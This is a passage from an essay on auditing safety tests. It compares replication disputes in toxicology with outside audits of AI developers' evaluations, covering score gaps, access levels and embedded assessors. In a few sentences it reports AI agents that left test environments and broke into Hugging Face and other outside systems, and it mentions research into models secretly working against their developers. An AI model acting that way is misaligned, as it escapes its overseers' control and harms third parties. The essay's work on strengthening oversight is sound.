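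The academics have a stronger argument about the controls. The FDA authors questioned some significant effects by comparing them with control animals from earlier studies. In *Misuse of Historical Controls in CLARITY-BPA*, Vandenberg, Prins and colleagues (2019) examined five outcomes and concluded that guideline endpoints are less reproducible than regulators had assumed. Endpoints that vary this much can hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. The positive control was also weak for males. In an earlier 90-day study at the same laboratory, the oestrogen had affected males mainly at 5 micrograms, ten times the highest oestrogen dose in CLARITY-BPA.

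The 2025 paper's NOAEL is open to question too. Among rats that stopped dosing at weaning, ovary weight averaged 136 milligrams at the top dose and 157 in the controls. The paper attributes the difference to unusually heavy ovaries in that control group, because controls in the lifelong group averaged 140. But the lifelong controls had received the dosing liquid every day, so the two control groups weren't interchangeable. Ovarian cysts were also more common at the top dose, as they were in rats given oestrogen. The paper calls the cysts harmless, partly because the increase was absent at two years. A more cautious reader could count these changes as harm and set the NOAEL at 2,500.

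Joint planning removed most of the arguments about the substance, the delivered dose and contamination. But the parties don't seem to have agreed in advance which pattern of results would count as harm, so they could still draw opposite conclusions from the same programme.

### The maize feeding studies

In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues at the University of Caen reported that rats developed more tumours and died earlier when they ate NK603, a maize that Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate its weedkiller Roundup. The team divided 200 Sprague-Dawley rats into single-sex groups of ten and followed them for two years. Some groups ate the maize, some drank water containing Roundup, and some ate maize sprayed with Roundup.

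The groups were too small for a tumour study in a strain that often develops tumours anyway. Near the end, 30% of the control females had tumours, compared with 50% to 80% in the nine treated groups. Even the largest difference, 8 rats in 10 compared with 3 in 10, would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The same percentages in groups of 50 would be very strong evidence of a real difference. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 as inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014.

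Public bodies in Europe funded three projects that tested modified maize again. GRACE fed rats another variety, MON810, for up to a year. The French project GMO90+ fed them NK603 or MON810 for six months. G-TwYST came closest to Séralini's design. For two years, it fed rats diets containing up to a third NK603, grown with and without Roundup. Its cancer study used groups of 50 animals of each sex. The European Union contributed about €6 million to GRACE and €3 million to G-TwYST, and GMO90+ cost about €2.5 million.

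None of the three projects found harm that its researchers attributed to the maize. G-TwYST's result is the most relevant because its large groups and long duration would probably have revealed effects as big as those Séralini described.

G-TwYST was still a varied re-run because it used Wistar rats instead of Sprague-Dawley. It can't rule out an effect that occurs only in Séralini's strain, although nothing in the original results gave good reason to expect one. None of the projects repeated the groups that drank Roundup in their water, so they left that part of his claim untested. An exact re-run would have covered both gaps, but with the same groups of ten it could have been just as inconclusive, so it made more sense to spend the money on a better test.

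### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2%. On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI reported that the released model scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The two tests differed in at least four ways.

| Setting | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Released version |
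| Computation | High, but not given exactly | Probably up to 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own, with a tool for running Python code |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set kept all the earlier problems. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. A model that solved those 45 and failed every added problem would still score 15.5% on the later set of 290.

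Much of the gap probably comes from how much computation o3 was allowed to use. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that its December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token budget tenfold, to 1 million, because models were increasingly exceeding the old one (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*).

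The model version also mattered, at least on other tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. But a similar gap appeared for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch suggested that the scaffold, the amount of computation and the set of problems might explain that gap, and did not mention a different version.

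Many people remembered OpenAI's 25% result without the settings used to get it, and then compared it with what the released product could do. That criticism is fairer than accusing OpenAI of inventing the result, which there is no need to assume.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and owns most of its problems. Epoch kept the right to run the benchmark and publish the scores, so it could report results that contradicted OpenAI's even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

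### More recent outside repeats

In September 2026, a draft of OpenAI's announcement of its model Astra gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation benchmark, and the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said that such adjustments before publication were normal. The foundation's own test supported OpenAI's result with a score of 99.9%, but Fortune (2026) notes that this depended on an especially powerful set-up. The test therefore confirms what Astra can do with those settings, and users with weaker ones may see lower scores.

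ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning rather than safety. Outside repeats of developers' safety tests are harder to find, which fits Reuel and colleagues' observation that two parties rarely report results for the same model and benchmark. One clear case is SecureBio's retest of o3 and o1 on virology questions, described earlier. SecureBio varied the test, and an exact repeat would probably have missed the improvement that the retest revealed.

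### Diagnosing a failed re-run

If a re-run gives a clearly different result, the auditor can look for the cause by changing one setting at a time, starting with checks that need no new runs. For an AI test, the auditor can compare the two scores on only the problems both sides used, and put both sets of stored answers through the same grader. If the gap disappears, the model's behaviour wasn't the cause.

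Otherwise the auditor starts from the outsider's configuration, switches one setting to the developer's value, runs the test, and restores the original value before trying the next setting. The invented results below show how this might have gone for a gap like o3's, with enough runs of each configuration to make chance differences small.

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| All of the outsider's settings | 10% |
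| Developer's model version only | 12% |
| Developer's token budget only | 13% |
| Developer's scaffold only | 11% |
| Developer's token budget and scaffold | 23% |
| All of the developer's settings | 25% |

The three single changes add up to 6 points, less than half of the 15-point gap. The budget and scaffold together add 13, perhaps because the outsider's scaffold couldn't use a larger budget. An auditor who stopped after the single changes would have missed this. It also helps to start from the developer's configuration and switch one setting at a time to the outsider's value. In this example, removing either the larger budget or the better scaffold would cause a large drop.

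Testing every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Three settings with two values each have 8 combinations, but ten have 1,024. The auditor should begin with the settings that have mattered most in similar tests, changing one at a time, and try pairs only if the single changes don't explain the difference in scores. If the developer's full configuration still doesn't reproduce the developer's score, the likely cause is an unlisted setting or a mistake in the original report, and the auditor then needs the original logs.

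In animal studies, testing each changed setting requires another experiment, which may take months or years. It is usually quicker to start with what the laboratory has kept, such as the rest of the batch, the feed or frozen tissue. For example, tests of stored brain tissue revealed the drug mix-up in Ricaurte's MDMA study.

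## Giving auditors access, independence and powers

An outsider who cannot reproduce a developer's test result will often need the developer's logs to find out why, and the developer can refuse to share them. Most other checks on an AI test also depend on records or models that the developer controls. The terms that the auditor and developer agree on before the audit therefore largely determine what the auditor can find.

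| The auditor can | Problem this could expose |
|---|---|
| See a log of every run, and the computing bills to compare it with | Unreported runs |
| Read complete prompts, limits, scaffold code and grader instructions | Undisclosed settings |
| Run new tests on the same version of the model | Results that don't repeat; tests too weak to find a danger |
| Speak to any employee in private | Invented records; problems that nobody wrote down |
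| Refuse a narrow scope or a company chaperone, and say so publicly | An audit designed to miss the problem |
| Publish unfavourable findings and list what the company withheld | Selective reporting of the audit itself |

The power to refuse is worth little if the auditor must keep quiet about it, because the company can then hire somebody more agreeable.

### Access levels

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes three access levels for outside evaluators. Each level sets both what evaluators can do with the model and what the company tells them about it.

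| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Settings and results they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send it questions and read the answers, sometimes with its reasoning, with filters off or on a helpful-only version | Standing instructions and tools; a list of safeguards; the company's brief statements about its own tests |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also train it on their own data, change its randomness settings and see the probability of each token | Randomness settings; test methods, sample sizes and how often the company ran the tests; filter thresholds |
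| AL3 ("white-box") | Also view and alter its internal activity, and test the safety filters separately | Design of the scaffold; full internal test reports; transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave |

At AL1, an auditor has to trust what the company says about its own tests. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Nobody could tell from that statement how many runs OpenAI had made or what token budget it had used.

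AL2 would reveal more of the settings that can change a score. It would also make rare behaviour easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular short answer once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who can only ask questions needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can read token probabilities can calculate the rate directly.

An auditor with AL3 access could compare a system card with the company's full internal reports. But AL3 access doesn't explicitly cover runs that the company abandoned before anyone wrote a report, so the auditor should specifically ask for the run log.

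Deeper access carries risks for the company. Token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and transcripts may contain hazardous details. The paper's remedies include letting auditors work on the company's own servers through temporary accounts, so that the weights never leave its premises.

Auditors need time as well. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week they can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but they can rarely design a new test or repeat one that failed. The drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

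Outside researchers also had little time to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a third researcher had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. Auditors who use AI agents this way should check a sample of the agents' work by hand, as they would with any other grader.

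### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The best current audits reach AAL-1. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.

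An AAL-1 auditor could therefore find a setting that appears in the company's documents but not in its system card, but probably couldn't find a run missing from those documents. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find such a run by comparing the documents with staff interviews or records of how the company used its computers. An auditor could rule out serious deception, such as a second set of logs, only at AAL-4.

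Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and they accept that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An audit that meets the near-term goal could therefore still miss a fraud as careful as the one at IBT.

They also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An audit of a June model with its filters on is weak evidence about a September model with different filters. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would gain influence if companies adopted the proposal. But the levels would also require those organisations to disclose how much they had taken on trust.

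AEF-1, a narrower standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, already sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess what is being tested. It doesn't specify which kind of access each evaluation needs, so two evaluators could claim to meet it with very different access. It may be more useful as a common form for describing an audit's conditions, and a shared standard should also shorten negotiations.

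### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Not seeing the design should matter little when METR checks a score, but it could matter more when METR judges whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behaviour, since that reliability may depend on the design.

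Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these publicly without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers have weaker rights, since they investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is on this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

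Redactions can remove most of the evidence a reader would need. In a separate project that began earlier, METR studied how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

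Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The reason is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. They have to treat METR's conclusion as expert judgement.

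METR's disclosure at least lets readers know when to do this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can reasonably give the published evidence in that report more weight.

The acceleration project also shows what an auditor can gain from private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators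 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but only someone with both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

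| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
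| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

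Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction. If the worst behaviour appears only in such a model, the public won't learn of it from Transluce. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney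 Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer, and that assessors had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.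 Outsiders can't judge who is right until one of them does. A dated list of requests and replies, like the one Transluce has promised, would largely settle the dispute.

The narrow scope is harder to defend as fulfilling Altman's promise, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But a narrow audit can still be good if its report doesn't claim more than it examined. Apollo can explain its limits publicly, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be a useful result if OpenAI's refusals were the cause.

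### Payment, redaction and choice of questions

These auditors depend less on fees than a contract toxicology laboratory does. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although it discloses that AI companies have given it access and free tokens. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

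Auditors who take no fee may still want the company to invite them back, and both companies choose their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, as well as waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They would also let auditors choose their own measures and let the company correct factual errors. METR can currently choose its questions at OpenAI only within the training run that it and OpenAI selected.

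Companies also want some control over when findings are published. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but not for a misleading score. A contract should set a maximum delay for both.

A pesticide company has similar influence over its studies, but a regulator receives the finished report in full. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee linked to the company under audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest sometimes giving regulators the full report, which would reduce the harm from redactions without revealing secrets to competitors.

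### What laboratory inspectors miss

Toxicology has had outside inspectors for decades, but they check compliance with Good Laboratory Practice, which covers records rather than test design. A laboratory can therefore pass every inspection with a test that couldn't detect harm.

Inspectors can also miss false records. In October 2019 the German animal welfare group SOKO Tierschutz released footage from LPT, a Hamburg laboratory company with GLP certification. An activist had filmed it while working undercover for several months at one of the company's sites. The allegations concerned the data as well as the treatment of dogs and monkeys. Staff had allegedly replaced a dead monkey with another without recording it, much as staff at IBT had done with rodents more than four decades earlier.

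An inspector who compared LPT's report with its records would have found the same number of monkeys in both, but a worker in the animal room could see the replacement happen. Campaigners later pointed out that LPT had also performed some of the studies in the EU's file on glyphosate. The allegations alone don't show that those studies were false, but they are a good reason to check the studies against specimens and other records.

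For AI developers, the equivalent of the animal room is the team that runs the tests, whose members know which runs they discarded and who asked them to try again. Employees will find it hard to tell an assessor this if the assessor must first notify the company of the conversation. Private interviews and legal protection for staff who report problems would make concealment riskier.

### Studies commissioned by authorities

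A more radical remedy is to stop producers from commissioning their own safety studies. In 2017 more than a million people signed a European Citizens' Initiative on glyphosate. One of its demands was that the EU base pesticide approvals only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The European Commission declined, arguing that companies should have to prove that their products are safe, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for studies from which companies profit.

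The authority could easily meet the objection about cost by charging the producer a fee, and it could choose the laboratory itself. The laboratory would then have no reason to please the producer, and the authority would already have every result, including the unfavourable ones. The authority could also choose the strain and doses before anyone knew which choice would suit the product.

Experimental evidence supports part of this proposal. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a trial with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central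 fund and measured some of the emissions again. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the new payment system. Remeasuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than deciding whether a model is safe. Still, the trial is much stronger evidence than a comparison of industry and government studies, because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random.

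The better objections are about competence. If a public body knows a model less well than its developer does, it might test the model with too little effort and wrongly find it safe. It can also make bad choices, work slowly or come under political pressure. Public control also doesn't guarantee agreement. Scientists drew opposite conclusions from the CLARITY-BPA programme even though the FDA's laboratory ran its core study.

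As a compromise, the EU's 2019 regulation that introduced notification of studies lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission studies that verify the evidence in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results. A similar system for AI could leave routine tests to developers and have a public institute repeat a few, chosen at random or because their results would decide whether a model is released. The developer would have to supply the model and its scaffold so that the institute didn't underestimate what the model could do.

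### Sanctions

Companies have so far faced few consequences for withholding pesticide studies in the EU. No company is known to have been penalised for the omissions that Mie and Rudén uncovered, and the stricter rules then applied to some of the pesticides were only those that should have applied earlier.

American law sets large fines for failing to report clinical trial results, but the FDA has been slow to enforce them. In 2007, Congress created a penalty of up to $10,000 a day for sponsors that still don't post required results after a formal notice. A year of fines could come to about $3.7 million per trial, before adjustments for inflation. The FDA didn't send its first formal notice until 2021, and in March 2026 it was still sending reminders about thousands of trials.

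The European Commission has stronger powers over AI than an embedded assessor, who can only complain publicly if a company refuses a request. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, it can also fine a provider for giving it incomplete or misleading information, or for denying it access to a model for an evaluation.

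The Commission has not yet fully tested these powers. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked outside systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

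California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro describes the case as being about OpenAI's conduct and safety culture, so it may not settle what a company must disclose about its tests.

A large maximum fine deters little if nobody is likely to discover the offence. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, but with a 5% chance of being caught, its expected fine is at most €30 million. It might accept that to release a valuable model a month earlier. Better access for auditors would make the same fine a stronger deterrent by raising the chance of detection.

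Publicity has produced results faster than fines, but less dependably. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it gave up any veto over METR's findings. This shift began before newspapers revealed the dispute, so their coverage of it can't have started the shift, although general public attention may have helped.

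OpenAI's promise shows that publicity can do little to enforce a commitment. Altman offered employee-like access in September, when the break-in was still in the news, and two months later the company signed narrower agreements. Critics could point out the difference, but they could not make OpenAI keep its promise.
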